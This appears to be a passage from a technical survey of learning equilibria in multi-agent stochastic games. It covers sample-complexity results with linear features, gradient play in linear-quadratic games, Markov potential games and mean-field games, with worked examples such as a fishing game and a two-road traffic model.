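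Unlike the earlier approximation theorems for general-sum games, this result does not assume that the players know the game, but it can require very many samples. In the two-boat fishing game with 10 rounds and cells of width $w$, $\nu$ is $20w$, so the quantisation error is $800w$. Reducing that error to 0.1 requires 8,000 cells, and limiting the additional sampling error to ε = 0.1 then requires about $10^{32}$ samples.

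### Rates from 2024 to 2026

*Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (Dai, Cui and Du, 2024) combines the strengths of the two 2023 results. Its sample complexity bound is polynomial in $m$, $H$ and $d$, grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and depends only logarithmically on the number of actions. Wang and colleagues needed a fixed bound on how far each policy is from equilibrium, which forced the players to explore uniformly. Dai, Cui and Du let this bound be random, as long as its average is small.

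However, their bound contains a factor of $\log S$, which they leave out of the stated rate. For the board game Go, with up to $3^{361}$ positions, this factor is only about 400. For a continuum of states it is infinite, so the theorem as stated does not apply. They also report a concurrent result by Fan and colleagues, which uses about $m^2d^2H^6/\varepsilon^2$ samples when learners can query a simulator at any state they have already visited.

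Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, review this line of work and name no later improvement for ordinary games with independent linear features. They study robust games, in which players evaluate policies under the worst transition kernel within a given distance of a nominal one. With a simulator that can sample from any state and action, their algorithm finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium from about $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples. It queries a chosen finite set of state-action pairs and uses the features to extend the estimates to all states.

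The paper presents this as a result for possibly infinite state spaces, but it assumes linearity for every joint policy, so by the argument above the agents can affect each other in at most $d$ states. In all other states, each agent faces a single-agent problem. The proof may need linearity for fewer policies, in which case the theorem would hold under a weaker assumption and cover more games.

Learning a robust equilibrium from ordinary play can be impossible. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives an example in which every algorithm has regret proportional to the number of episodes. The worst case leads with some probability to a state where the players must know which of two games they are in, which ordinary play does not reveal. Gai and Shi avoid this by letting the agents sample from kernels inside the uncertainty set, and obtain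 a regret of about $dAH^2\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes.

*Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) gives a regret bound whose main term depends on the number of states in finite games and on the feature dimension in linear ones. Errors from an imperfect model or an inexact solution of each round's game add to the regret in every episode, so their total grows in proportion to the number of episodes $K$. Some of the fastest rates, such as the one in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025), are still for games with finitely many states.

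The table assumes rewards of order 1 per round and omits constants and logarithms.

| Result | Game | Equilibrium | Samples for error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | zero-sum, linear | Nash | $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
| Jin, Liu and Yu | zero-sum, complete linear class | Nash | $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, no efficient algorithm |
| Cui and colleagues | general-sum, own features | coarse correlated | $m^4H^{10}d^4/\varepsilon^4$ |
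| Wang and colleagues | general-sum, own features | coarse correlated | $m^2H^6d^4A^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
| Dai, Cui and Du | general-sum, own features | coarse correlated | polynomial in $m,H,d$, times $\log S/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Gai and Shi | robust general-sum, own features | robust coarse correlated | $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$, with a simulator |

### Independent learners in discounted zero-sum games

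The agents in all of these algorithms coordinate, either through a central learner or through a common schedule and shared random numbers. *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies players who learn from their own payoffs alone. Each player keeps two sets of weights. It updates the fast set by a form of stochastic gradient descent and moves the slow set a small step towards the fast set at each update. The player computes its policy from the slow weights, so the policy changes slowly, as in the algorithm of Donmez and colleagues.

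For linear features, Chen and colleagues prove a polynomial sample bound for last-iterate convergence to a Nash equilibrium. Their method also finds a best response if the opponent stops changing its policy.

Slow weights alone do not prevent divergence. In the example with two states and random exploration, the fast weight would settle at 1.08 times the slow one, and the slow one would then grow without bound. A convergence proof for linear features therefore needs a condition on the features or the data.

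### Nearest neighbours

Nonparametric methods use no features and assume only that the solution is smooth. Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games*, estimate a state's value by averaging over nearby training states. They assume a compact state space in $\mathbb R^k$ and an optimal value function whose values at two states differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. They also assume that a softened optimal policy, which chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability, is Lipschitz. The softening is necessary because the exact optimal policy usually jumps where two actions are equally good.

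Averaging over points within a distance $w$ causes an error of up to $Lw$. Keeping this error below ε requires training data in each of about $(L/\varepsilon)^k$ small cubes. This number grows exponentially with the dimension of the state, as the number of cells did.

The smoothness assumption suits zero-sum games better than general-sum ones, whose equilibrium values can jump even when the rewards are continuous.

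### Deep networks

The linear theorems assume that the features are given, whereas a deep network learns them. The closest results let the learner choose features from a given collection. Cui and colleagues list a 2022 bound by Ni and colleagues for low-rank games that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate features, but with the square of the number of joint actions. Jin, Liu and Yu cover feature selection in zero-sum games, with a bound that is also logarithmic in the number of candidates.

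The general theorem of Jin, Liu and Yu applies to any class of functions, including networks, if the class is complete and has a small Bellman–Eluder dimension. Network size is not the main obstacle, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of functions. A network with a million 32-bit weights represents at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ functions, and the logarithm of this number is about 22 million. But their examples of small dimension are tables, linear and kernel classes, hidden states and feature selection, not deep networks. Completeness is also hard to check for a network because it concerns the update of every function the network can represent.

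Wang and colleagues have a second algorithm for general function classes, with weaker completeness conditions that apply to each player separately, but its guarantee is also weaker. The players draw one joint policy at the start of each episode, and the theorem rules out gains only from deviations within a given class of policies that ignore the past. For example, suppose that under the drawn policy Column plays Left throughout a ten-round episode or Right throughout, with equal probability, and Row earns 1 in each round for matching. Row earns 5 on average with any policy that ignores the past, but 9.5 by watching Column's first move and copying it from then on.

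In practice, methods such as independent PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm in which every agent trains its own network, often work well. Cui and colleagues call this surprising because each network's estimates ignore the changes in the other agents' policies. Their guarantee does not explain this success because it relies on policy replay, which independent PPO does not use.

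## Linear-quadratic games, potential games and very large populations

Methods such as independent PPO adjust each agent's policy parameters directly, following an estimated gradient of that agent's own return. Researchers have analysed this kind of learning on continuous states in a few classes of games whose structure makes the analysis easier. In a linear-quadratic game, each player's cost is an explicit function of a few parameters. In a Markov potential game, a single function gives what every player gains by deviating. A mean-field game has so many similar players that no individual affects the others.

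### A continuous game with two parameters

In a linear-quadratic game, the next state is a linear function of the state and the actions, and costs are quadratic. In the smallest case, the state $x$ is a real number, two players choose real numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$, and

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+b_1u_{1,t}+b_2u_{2,t}.$$

Each round costs player $i$ the amount $q_ix_t^2+r_iu_{i,t}^2$, with $q_i,r_i>0$, and the players minimise their total costs without discounting. Suppose each player uses a linear policy $u_i=-k_ix$ with a constant coefficient $k_i$. Then $x_t=c^tx_0$ with $c=a-b_1k_1-b_2k_2$, and player $i$'s total cost is a geometric series:

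$$J_i(k_1,k_2)=\sum_{t=0}^\infty(q_i+r_ik_i^2)\,c^{2t}x_0^2=\frac{(q_i+r_ik_i^2)\,x_0^2}{1-c^2}\qquad\text{if }|c|<1.$$

If $|c|\ge1$, the state does not die out and the cost is infinite (unless $x_0=0$).

The game has a continuum of states and actions, but each player learns only one number. Considering only linear policies is no real restriction, because a player's best reply to a linear policy, among all policies, is itself linear. The earlier existence theorems do not apply, since the transitions are deterministic and the costs unbounded. Salizzoni, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Nash equilibria in scalar discrete-time linear quadratic games*, proved directly that an equilibrium in linear policies exists. They take $a>0$ and $b_1=b_2=1$, which loses no generality apart from the trivial case $a=0$. Let $h(k_1)$ be player 1's best reply to player 2's best reply to $k_1$, minus $k_1$.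 This function is continuous, positive at $0$ and negative at $a$, so it has a zero in between. The equilibrium values of $k_2$ are roots of a polynomial of degree five that always has one root below $0$ and one above $a$. All equilibria lie between $0$ and $a$, so there are at most three.

In gradient play, each player repeatedly moves $k_i$ a small step against the derivative of its own cost,

$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial k_i}=2x_0^2\,\frac{r_ik_i(1-c^2)-b_i\,c\,(q_i+r_ik_i^2)}{(1-c^2)^2}.$$

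A player can estimate this derivative by trying slightly different coefficients and comparing costs, without knowing $a$ or the other player's coefficient. The costs go to infinity as $|c|$ approaches 1, which keeps the system stable if the steps are small, but a large step can take $|c|$ past 1.

Take $a=2$, $b_i=r_i=1$, $q_i=1/2$ and $x_0=1$. If nobody acts, the state doubles in every round, so someone has to act, but each player would rather leave the work to the other. The game has three equilibria:

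| $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $c$ | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2.87 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Gradient play almost never ends at the symmetric equilibrium. Near that equilibrium, a player's derivative rises by $6.64h$ when their own coefficient rises by a small $h$, and by $6.77h$ when the other player's coefficient does. If player 1's coefficient is $h$ above the equilibrium value and player 2's is $h$ below it, player 1's derivative is therefore $-0.13h$, and player 1 moves further up. By symmetry, player 2 moves further down. With a step size of 0.05, the difference between their coefficients grows tenfold in about 360 steps.

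With small steps, play then settles at one of the unequal equilibria. It cannot cycle in this example because each player's derivative always increases with the other's coefficient, and a smooth two-variable system with this property has no cycles.

Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026), in *On Two-Player Scalar Discrete-Time Linear Quadratic Games*, found the same pattern when players alternate best replies instead of taking gradient steps. The socially desirable equilibria repel the best-reply process, which ends at worse ones. For players with equal costs, $b_i=1$, $\sigma=q/r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, they also proved that there are three equilibria exactly when

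$$|a|>\sqrt\sigma+\sqrt{\sigma+1/\gamma}.$$

With $\sigma=1/2$ the threshold is 1.93 without discounting and 2.03 for $\gamma=0.8$. At $a=2$, this much discounting therefore removes the two unequal equilibria.

### When gradient play does not converge

With more state variables, gradient play can fail to converge at all. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, studied games in which the state $z$ is a vector with $z_{t+1}=Az_t+\sum_iB_iu_{i,t}$. Player $i$ pays $z^\top Q_iz+u_i^\top R_iu_i$ per round and uses a policy $u_i=-K_iz$ with a matrix $K_i$. The gradient of its cost is

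$$2\,(R_iK_i-B_i^\top P_i\bar A)\,\Sigma_K,$$

where $\bar A=A-\sum_jB_jK_j$ governs the state under the current policies, $z^\top P_iz$ is player $i$'s cost from state $z$, and $\Sigma_K$ is the expected sum of $zz^\top$ along the path.

If $\Sigma_K$ has full rank, the players' gradients are all zero only at a Nash equilibrium. When the other players' policies are fixed, player $i$ faces a single-agent linear-quadratic problem, and earlier work had shown that a policy with zero gradient in such a problem is optimal. Gradient play can therefore stop only at a Nash equilibrium, but it may never reach one.

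Mazumdar and colleagues test an equilibrium by computing the matrix of derivatives of all players' gradients there. If some of its eigenvalues have negative real parts, small disturbances grow in some directions, as in the scalar example. If others have positive real parts, the equilibrium is a saddle. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that the nearby starting points from which gradient play converges to a saddle form a set of measure zero. With probability one, players who start at random near a saddle do not converge to it, even with arbitrarily small steps.

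They then searched for such games at random. The games had two players, two state variables and one control per player, with

$$B_1=\begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix},\quad B_2=\begin{bmatrix}b\\1\end{bmatrix},\quad Q_1=\begin{bmatrix}0.01&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\quad Q_2=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&q\end{bmatrix},\quad R_1=0.01,\quad R_2=r.$$

For each setting of $b$, $q$ and $r$, they drew 1,000 matrices $A$ with entries uniform on $[0,1]$, found an equilibrium numerically and checked its eigenvalues. Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that gradient play avoids. With $b=0$, the share was at least 5% for every $q$ and $r$ they tried and peaked near $r=0.35$ and $q=0.01$. They found no such games when they varied $b$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ with $q=0.01$ and $r=0.1$. These findings are hard to reconcile near $b=0$, where the settings almost coincide.

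The percentages count games in which gradient play avoids the equilibrium that the search found. Some of these games may have other equilibria that attract gradient play, as the scalar example does, so the percentages do not show that learning fails in all of them. For two of the games, Mazumdar and colleagues also ran gradient play from random points within 0.25 of the equilibrium, with a step size of 0.05. In both, the players moved away and ended in a cycle, and the time averages of their coefficients did not approach the equilibrium either. At the equilibrium of the first game the eigenvalues are 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06, so disturbances shrink quickly in two directions and grow slowly in the other two.

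### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the cross terms in the matrix of derivatives have opposite signs and cannot make disturbances grow. In the scalar example they can, because both are positive. Mazumdar and colleagues note that no equilibrium of a zero-sum linear-quadratic game can be the kind of saddle that gradient play avoids.

Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, proved convergence from a large set of starting points, for an algorithm in which the players do not learn simultaneously. One player minimises the cost $x^\top Qx+u^\top R^uu-v^\top R^vv$ by choosing $u=-Kx$, and the other maximises it by choosing $v=-Lx$. For each $L$, the minimiser runs gradient descent until it has found its best reply. The maximiser then takes one gradient step, and the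 algorithm projects $L$ back onto the set

$$\Omega=\{L:\;Q-L^\top R^vL\ge\zeta I\}$$

for a small $\zeta>0$. With this nested scheme, a player never learns against a moving opponent.

A scalar case shows the purpose of the projection. Let $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+v_t$ with cost $x^2+u^2-4v^2$. At the equilibrium, the minimiser's coefficient is about 0.76 and the maximiser's is about −0.19, so the maximiser pushes the state away from zero. If the maximiser used −0.6 instead, the minimiser could choose a coefficient just above 0.6 and make the state shrink arbitrarily slowly. Each round would cost about $-0.08\,x^2$, so the total cost would have no lower bound. The projection prevents this by keeping the maximiser's coefficient strictly between −0.5 and 0.5.

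Zhang and colleagues assume that the maximiser's equilibrium policy satisfies $Q-L^{*\top}R^vL^*>0$, so that $\Omega$ can contain it, and that the standard condition for the game to have a value holds. From any starting $L$ in $\Omega$, the squared length of the projected gradient, averaged over the maximiser's first $t$ steps, falls as $1/t$. Close to the equilibrium, each step reduces the error by a constant factor. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) keeps the leader–follower order but removes the projection and replaces the leader's gradient with the natural gradient, which divides out $\Sigma_K$.

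### General-sum games with noise

Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium…*, proved a positive result for any number of players who all update at once. Their games end after $T$ rounds, and Gaussian noise with covariance $W$ disturbs the state in each round. Each player has a separate matrix $K_{i,t}$ for every round and updates it by the natural gradient:

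$$K_{i,t}\leftarrow K_{i,t}-2\eta\,\Big(R_{i,t}K_{i,t}-B_{i,t}^\top P_{i,t+1}\big(A_t-\textstyle\sum_jB_{j,t}K_{j,t}\big)\Big).$$

They assume that the game has a unique equilibrium $K^*$ in linear policies. They measure progress by the extra cost that each player's current policy would cause if the others already played their equilibrium policies. For small enough steps $\eta$, the sum of these extra costs shrinks by a constant factor per step if

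$$\frac{\sigma_X^5}{\|\Sigma_{K^*}\|}>20(N-1)^2T^2d\;\frac{\gamma_B^4\,\big(\max_iC_i(K^*)+\psi\big)^4}{\sigma_Q^2\,\sigma_R^2}\Big(\frac{\bar\rho^{2T}-1}{\bar\rho^2-1}\Big)^2 .$$

Here $N$ is the number of players, $d$ is the dimension of the state, and $\sigma_X$ is the smallest mean square of the initial state or variance of the noise in any direction. The matrix $\Sigma_{K^*}$ is the sum of $\mathbb E[x_tx_t^\top]$ over all rounds at equilibrium, $\gamma_B$ is the largest norm of any $B_{i,t}$, and $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_R$ are the smallest eigenvalues of the cost matrices. Player $i$'s equilibrium cost is $C_i(K^*)$, $\psi$ measures how bad the initial policies are, and $\bar\rho>1$ bounds the state's growth per round.

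This inequality requires the noise to be spread evenly over directions and rounds, and the players' controls to have a weak effect on the state. Hambly and colleagues interpret it as a requirement for enough noise, but the overall amount does not matter. If all variances double, including that of the initial state, then $\sigma_X$, $\Sigma_{K^*}$ and all costs double, and both sides of the inequality grow by a factor of 16.

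How weak follows from three simple bounds. At equilibrium each player's cost is at least $\sigma_Q\|\Sigma_{K^*}\|$. The norm $\|\Sigma_{K^*}\|$ is at least $(T+1)\sigma_X$, and the fraction with $\bar\rho$ is at least $T$. The condition can therefore hold only if

$$\frac{\gamma_B^2\,\sigma_Q}{\sigma_R}<\frac{1}{\sqrt{20d}\,(N-1)\,T^2\,(T+1)^{5/2}} .$$

In their two-player example with $T=2$, the norms of the $B_i$ are about 0.05 and the condition holds. For two players, two state variables and $T=10$, the left side of the condition must be below $4\times10^{-6}$.

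They also reran the first of the cycling games of Mazumdar and colleagues with $T=10$. The left side is 2 in this game, so the theorem does not apply at any noise level. The natural gradient nevertheless brought both players within 0.5% of the equilibrium cost in 1,000 steps when they started within 0.25 or 0.3 of the equilibrium, for noise variances from 0 to 10. Even without noise, learning diverged only from a larger starting radius of 0.42 with steps of 0.001, and raising player 2's step size to 0.01 made it converge again.

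Noise therefore cannot be the main reason learning succeeds in this experiment. The rerun also differs from the original because it has a finite horizon, uses a separate policy for each round and follows the natural gradient, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these changes. The natural gradient alone can change which equilibria attract learning. At an equilibrium, the derivatives of the ordinary gradients equal those of the natural gradients multiplied by $\Sigma_K$. This factor only changes the speed of learning in a single-agent problem, but it can change the signs of the eigenvalues in a game with several state variables.

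The positive and negative theorems are consistent because they concern different games and algorithms:

| | Non-convergence | Zero-sum convergence | Convergence with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players' interests | arbitrary | opposed | arbitrary |
| Horizon | infinite | infinite | finite |
| Policy | one matrix per player | one matrix per player | one matrix per player and round |
| Updates | simultaneous | nested | simultaneous |
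| Main condition | a saddle equilibrium | a bound on the maximiser's policy | weak control, evenly spread noise |

The third result does not always extend to stationary policies as the horizon grows. *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (2025) computes finite-horizon equilibria by working backwards from the last round. In its experiments with a one-dimensional state, the first-round policies always approached a stationary equilibrium as the horizon grew. With more dimensions they converged less often, and some oscillated forever even though a stationary equilibrium existed. Levy's bit-string game has the same problem.

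Recent work on infinite-horizon games mostly proves convergence only from starting points near an equilibrium. *Certified Nash Equilibrium Learning for Nonzero-Sum Jump-Diffusion Games* (2026) studies continuous-time games whose state can jump. Under an added assumption, its policy iteration converges locally at a geometric rate. *Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) seeks checkable conditions for local convergence. In *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026), each player fits a linear model of the state that includes only its own control. In an example with two equilibria, different runs reached different equilibria or oscillated.

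### One function for all players

A stochastic game is a Markov potential game if there is a function $\Phi$ of the joint policy and the starting state such that

$$V_i^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s)-V_i^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}(s)=\Phi^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s)-\Phi^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}(s)$$

for every player $i$, every starting state $s$ and all policies, where $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the other players' policies. Whenever one player switches, the potential $\Phi$ changes by exactly the amount that player gains or loses. In a team with one shared reward, $\Phi$ is the shared value.

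The definition implies that player $i$'s value and $\Phi$ have the same gradient with respect to player $i$'s parameters. When all players take gradient steps on their own values with the same step size $\eta$, they jointly take one gradient step on $\Phi$, without communicating. If the gradient of $\Phi$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and $\eta$ is at most $1/L$, each joint step raises $\Phi$ by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla\Phi\|^2$. If rewards are bounded, $\Phi$ is bounded too, so the gradient converges to zero and play cannot cycle.

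The scalar linear-quadratic game is not a potential game, although its two players are identical. If it had a potential $\Phi$, the mixed second derivatives of $J_1$ and $J_2$ with respect to $k_1$ and $k_2$ would be equal, because both would equal that of $\Phi$. At the equilibrium $(1,0.5)$ they are 8.9 and 4.4.

A potential also guarantees that approximate equilibria exist for a fixed distribution of starting states. If a joint policy brings $\Phi$ within ε of its least upper bound, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, since the deviation would raise $\Phi$ by the same amount. This argument needs no continuity, compactness or densities, so Levy's constructions do not rule out these equilibria.

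A vanishing gradient does not by itself imply an equilibrium. In the best case, with one free action distribution per state, the gain from a best reply is at most a first-order gain along the gradient times a coverage factor, which is the largest ratio of how often the best reply visits a region of states to how often current play does. On a continuum of states this factor can be infinite, for instance when the transitions are deterministic. In the fishing game it is at most 9 if the initial stock is uniform on $[0,1]$. Current play then visits every region with a discounted density of at least $1-\gamma=0.2$, and next-state densities are at most 2, so the best reply's density is at most $0.2+0.8\cdot2=1.8$.

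### How restrictive the condition is

A stochastic game need not be a potential game even if the one-round game in every state has a potential, so that $r_i(s,a)=\varphi(s,a)+g_i(s,a_{-i})$. Player $i$'s action does not affect $g_i$ in the current round, but it can affect the next state, and with it the future values of $g_i$. The proof in *Learning in Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games with Potentials* (2021), by Mguni and colleagues, splits each player's value in the same way into a common part and a remainder, and works backwards through the rounds. The remainder must be the same in every next state, or a player can gain by steering the state towards a higher remainder.

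A remainder that depends only on the others' actions can still prevent a stochastic game from having a potential if the others react to the state. Suppose Row earns 1 when Column plays Left and 0 otherwise, Column always earns 0, and Row's action decides whether the next state is High or Low. In each state the one-round game has a constant potential. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose Row switches from always choosing Low to always choosing High. Row gains 9 if Column plays Left only in High, and loses 9 if Column plays Left only in Low. If the stochastic game had a potential $\Phi$, Column's switch between these two policies would not change $\Phi$, because Column always earns 0. Row's switch would then have to change $\Phi$ by the same amount in both cases, but Row gains 9 in one and loses 9 in the other, so the game has no potential.

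Games in which the players' actions never affect the state qualify if every one-round game has a potential, but they lack much of what makes a game dynamic.

The fishing game narrowly fails the condition, even though each one-round game has a potential because a boat's reward depends only on the stock and its own action. Suppose boat $i$ fishes with a constant probability $p_i$ and the initial stock is 1/2. The expected discounted sum of stocks is $S=1.5/(0.6+\tfrac{2}{15}(p_1+p_2))$, and boat $i$'s value is $p_i(S/3-0.5)$. If boat 1 always fishes and boat 2 goes from never fishing to fishing half the time, boat 1's value falls by 0.057. If boat 2 fishes half the time and boat 1 goes from never to always fishing, boat 2's value falls by 0.0625. A potential would require these two decreases to be equal.

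Since the losses are nearly equal, an approximate potential may still exist. In a Markov α-potential game, the change in $\Phi$ may differ from the deviating player's gain by up to $\alpha$, and a joint policy that maximises $\Phi$ is an α-equilibrium. For the four policy changes in the fishing example, $\alpha$ must be at least 0.0014, a quarter of the difference between the two losses. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) applies the idea to linear-quadratic games in continuous time, where the players update their policies simultaneously and independently by gradient descent.

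*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) develops episodic and fully online algorithms for such games and applies them to congestion games. It also reviews results for exact potentials, including convergence results for average rewards and the convergence of independent natural policy gradient with constant learning rates to an equilibrium policy. When players learn from samples, one method attains a Nash regret of order $T^{4/5}$ over $T$ episodes. Nash regret is the sum over episodes of the most that any player could have gained by deviating. The average possible gain per episode therefore falls as $T^{-1/5}$, so reducing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many episodes.

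### Potential games on continuous states

*Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018), by Macua and colleagues, treats games whose states are real vectors and whose players must satisfy constraints. Solving the general problem requires searching over all functions of the state, so they restrict each policy to a family $\pi(\cdot,w)$ with a finite parameter vector $w$. If the restricted game has a potential, they can find an equilibrium by solving a single optimisation problem over all players' parameters. As with quantised policies, a player might still gain by switching to a policy outside the family.

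*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022), by Ding and colleagues, gives a sample-based algorithm with linear function approximation. All players start with uniformly random actions. In each data-collection round, player $i$ draws two random numbers $h_i$ and $h_i'$ from a geometric distribution with parameter $1-\gamma$, and play runs from a fresh starting state for $\max_i(h_i+h_i')$ steps. Because a geometric time exceeds $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, the state at time $h_i$ is a sample from the discounted distribution of visited states, and the undiscounted sum of the next $h_i'$ rewards is an unbiased estimate of a discounted return. Each player fits a weighted sum of its own features $\phi_i(s,a_i)$ to these returns and uses the fitted values to improve its policy.

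With exact gradients, the independent method of Ding and colleagues needs a number of steps that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and does not explicitly depend on the number of states. With sampling and function approximation, the number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^5$, and the state space may be infinite. The bounds contain a coverage factor like the one above, and the features must fit each player's values. If the features must fit these values for all policies of the other players, the earlier limit also applies, so players can affect each other in at most $d$ states.

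The algorithm also needs restarts from a common starting distribution and a shared signal for when each data-collection round ends, so the players are independent only in how they update.

### The limit of many players

In a mean-field game, each of $N$ similar players has its own state, and the other players affect it only through the distribution of their states. For example, a driver cares how many cars are on the road but not whose they are. If the players randomise independently and $N$ is large, the law of large numbers makes this distribution almost deterministic, and one player's deviation hardly changes it. Each player then faces a single-agent problem with a known population distribution.

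A mean-field equilibrium is a policy and a population path such that the policy is optimal against the path, and the population follows the path if everyone uses the policy. *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost* (2016), by Saldi, Başar and Raginsky, proves that such an equilibrium exists for discounted games whose states lie in a complete separable metric space. If all $N$ players use the mean-field policy, their policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium when $N$ is large enough. Each player needs to observe only its own state.

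Existence is easier here than in Levy's games because the fixed point can be a distribution over states and actions in each round, instead of a policy. Against a fixed population path, any mixture of two optimal distributions is also optimal, so the set of best replies is convex. Expected costs that are continuous in the state, the action and the population are also continuous in these distributions under weak convergence. Ever finer stripes are not a problem, since in the limit players do not need to coordinate their randomisation with any particular opponent.

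### Learning a mean-field equilibrium

A natural algorithm alternates between learning an optimal policy against the current population estimate, for instance by Q-learning, and updating the estimate to the population that this policy produces. The learning step is a single-agent problem, so the single-agent results on continuous states apply. The algorithm may still cycle because a small change in the population estimate can change the optimal policy abruptly.

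Suppose a large population of drivers chooses between roads A and B every day. If a share $m$ takes road A, a driver gets $1.2-m$ from road A and $m$ from road B. The equilibrium share is 0.6, where both roads are worth 0.6. If drivers estimate that $m=0$, everyone's best reply is road A, so the next estimate is 1. Everyone then prefers road B, and the estimate returns to 0.

Regularisation can prevent such jumps by rewarding randomness. If each driver also receives $\tau$ times the entropy of its choice, the best reply is to take road A with probability $1/(1+e^{-(1.2-2m)/\tau})$. This probability changes by at most $1/(2\tau)$ per unit of $m$, so the update is a contraction for $\tau>1/2$. With $\tau=1$ the shares converge to about 0.533, while with $\tau=0.4$ they oscillate. In the original game, a driver could gain about 0.06 per day at the share of 0.533 by switching to always taking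 road A. A smaller $\tau$ would reduce this error, but the update stops being a contraction if $\tau$ is too small.

*Q-Learning in Regularized Mean-field Games* (2020), by Anahtarcı, Karıksız and Saldi, adds regularisation to a discounted mean-field game. The learner estimates action values by fitted Q-learning, which repeatedly fits a function to sampled targets. The error analysis needs milder assumptions than it does without regularisation. It relies on a duality by which the optimal action probabilities are a Lipschitz function of the action values if the regulariser is strongly convex. The paper leaves general state and action spaces to future work, because the duality would then have to hold for functions on infinite-dimensional sets.

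With finitely many actions, part of the argument extends to general state spaces at once, since the duality is then needed only for the finite list of action values at each state. For entropy regularisation, a change of at most $e$ in the action values changes the action probabilities at any state by at most $e/\tau$ in total. Suppose that the optimal action values change by at most $L_Q$ and the next-state distributions by at most $L_P$ per unit of change in the population, in total variation. Suppose also that the transitions shrink the total variation distance between any two state distributions by at least a factor $\delta<1$ under every policy. The exact population update is then a contraction in total variation if

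$$\frac{L_Q}{\tau}+L_P+\delta<1 .$$

The last assumption requires noise, because under a deterministic rule that never merges two states, $\delta$ is 1 and the condition fails. The calculation covers only exact updates, so a learning guarantee must also bound the errors in the fitted values, which repeated fitting can amplify.

### Finite populations

With $N$ players, the realised population differs from its limit, and each player has some influence on it. In the road example, suppose each of $N$ drivers independently takes road A with probability 0.6. Because a driver adds to the traffic on the road they take, road A is worth $0.6-0.4/N$ to them on average and road B is worth $0.6-0.6/N$. A driver who switches to always taking road A therefore gains $0.08/N$ on average, which is 0.008 for ten drivers. The gain is this small because the values are linear in $m$, so random fluctuations in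 the share average out. If the values have kinks at the equilibrium, the fluctuations do not average out and the gain is of order $1/\sqrt N$.

If payoffs jump as the population's behaviour changes, the mean-field error may not vanish as the number of players grows. Suppose road A is worth 1 when at most 60% of drivers use it and 0 otherwise, and road B is always worth 1. In the infinite-population limit, it is an equilibrium for each driver to take road A with probability 0.6. With a large finite number of drivers who randomise independently in this way, more than 60% take road A on about half of all days, so each driver can gain about 0.3 per day on average by always taking road B. Mean-field theorems therefore assume that costs and transitions depend continuously on the population distribution.

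On continuous state spaces, the error also depends on how the population affects each player. If only a few averages matter, such as the mean position, they fluctuate by about $1/\sqrt N$. If the whole distribution matters and costs are only Lipschitz in the Wasserstein distance, the general bound for states in $\mathbb R^d$ shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$ when $d\ge3$. For 1,000 players and $d=6$, $1/\sqrt N$ is about 0.03 and $N^{-1/d}$ is about 0.32.

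Hambly and colleagues connect large populations to gradient play through their noise condition. If each player's effect on the joint state is at most a constant divided by $N$, the right side of the condition shrinks as $1/N^2$, so the condition holds once $N$ is large enough. However, this scaling leaves each player almost unable to influence the state for its own benefit. In a typical mean-field game, each player controls its own state strongly and everyone else's weakly. If the joint state lists all individual states, the norms of the $B_i$ do not shrink with $N$, so the theorem does not become easier to apply.

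Hambly and colleagues also describe a result by Roudneshin and colleagues for linear-quadratic games in which identical players interact only through an aggregate of their states and actions. The equilibrium is unique, and the proof that policy gradient converges to it reduces to the single-agent case.
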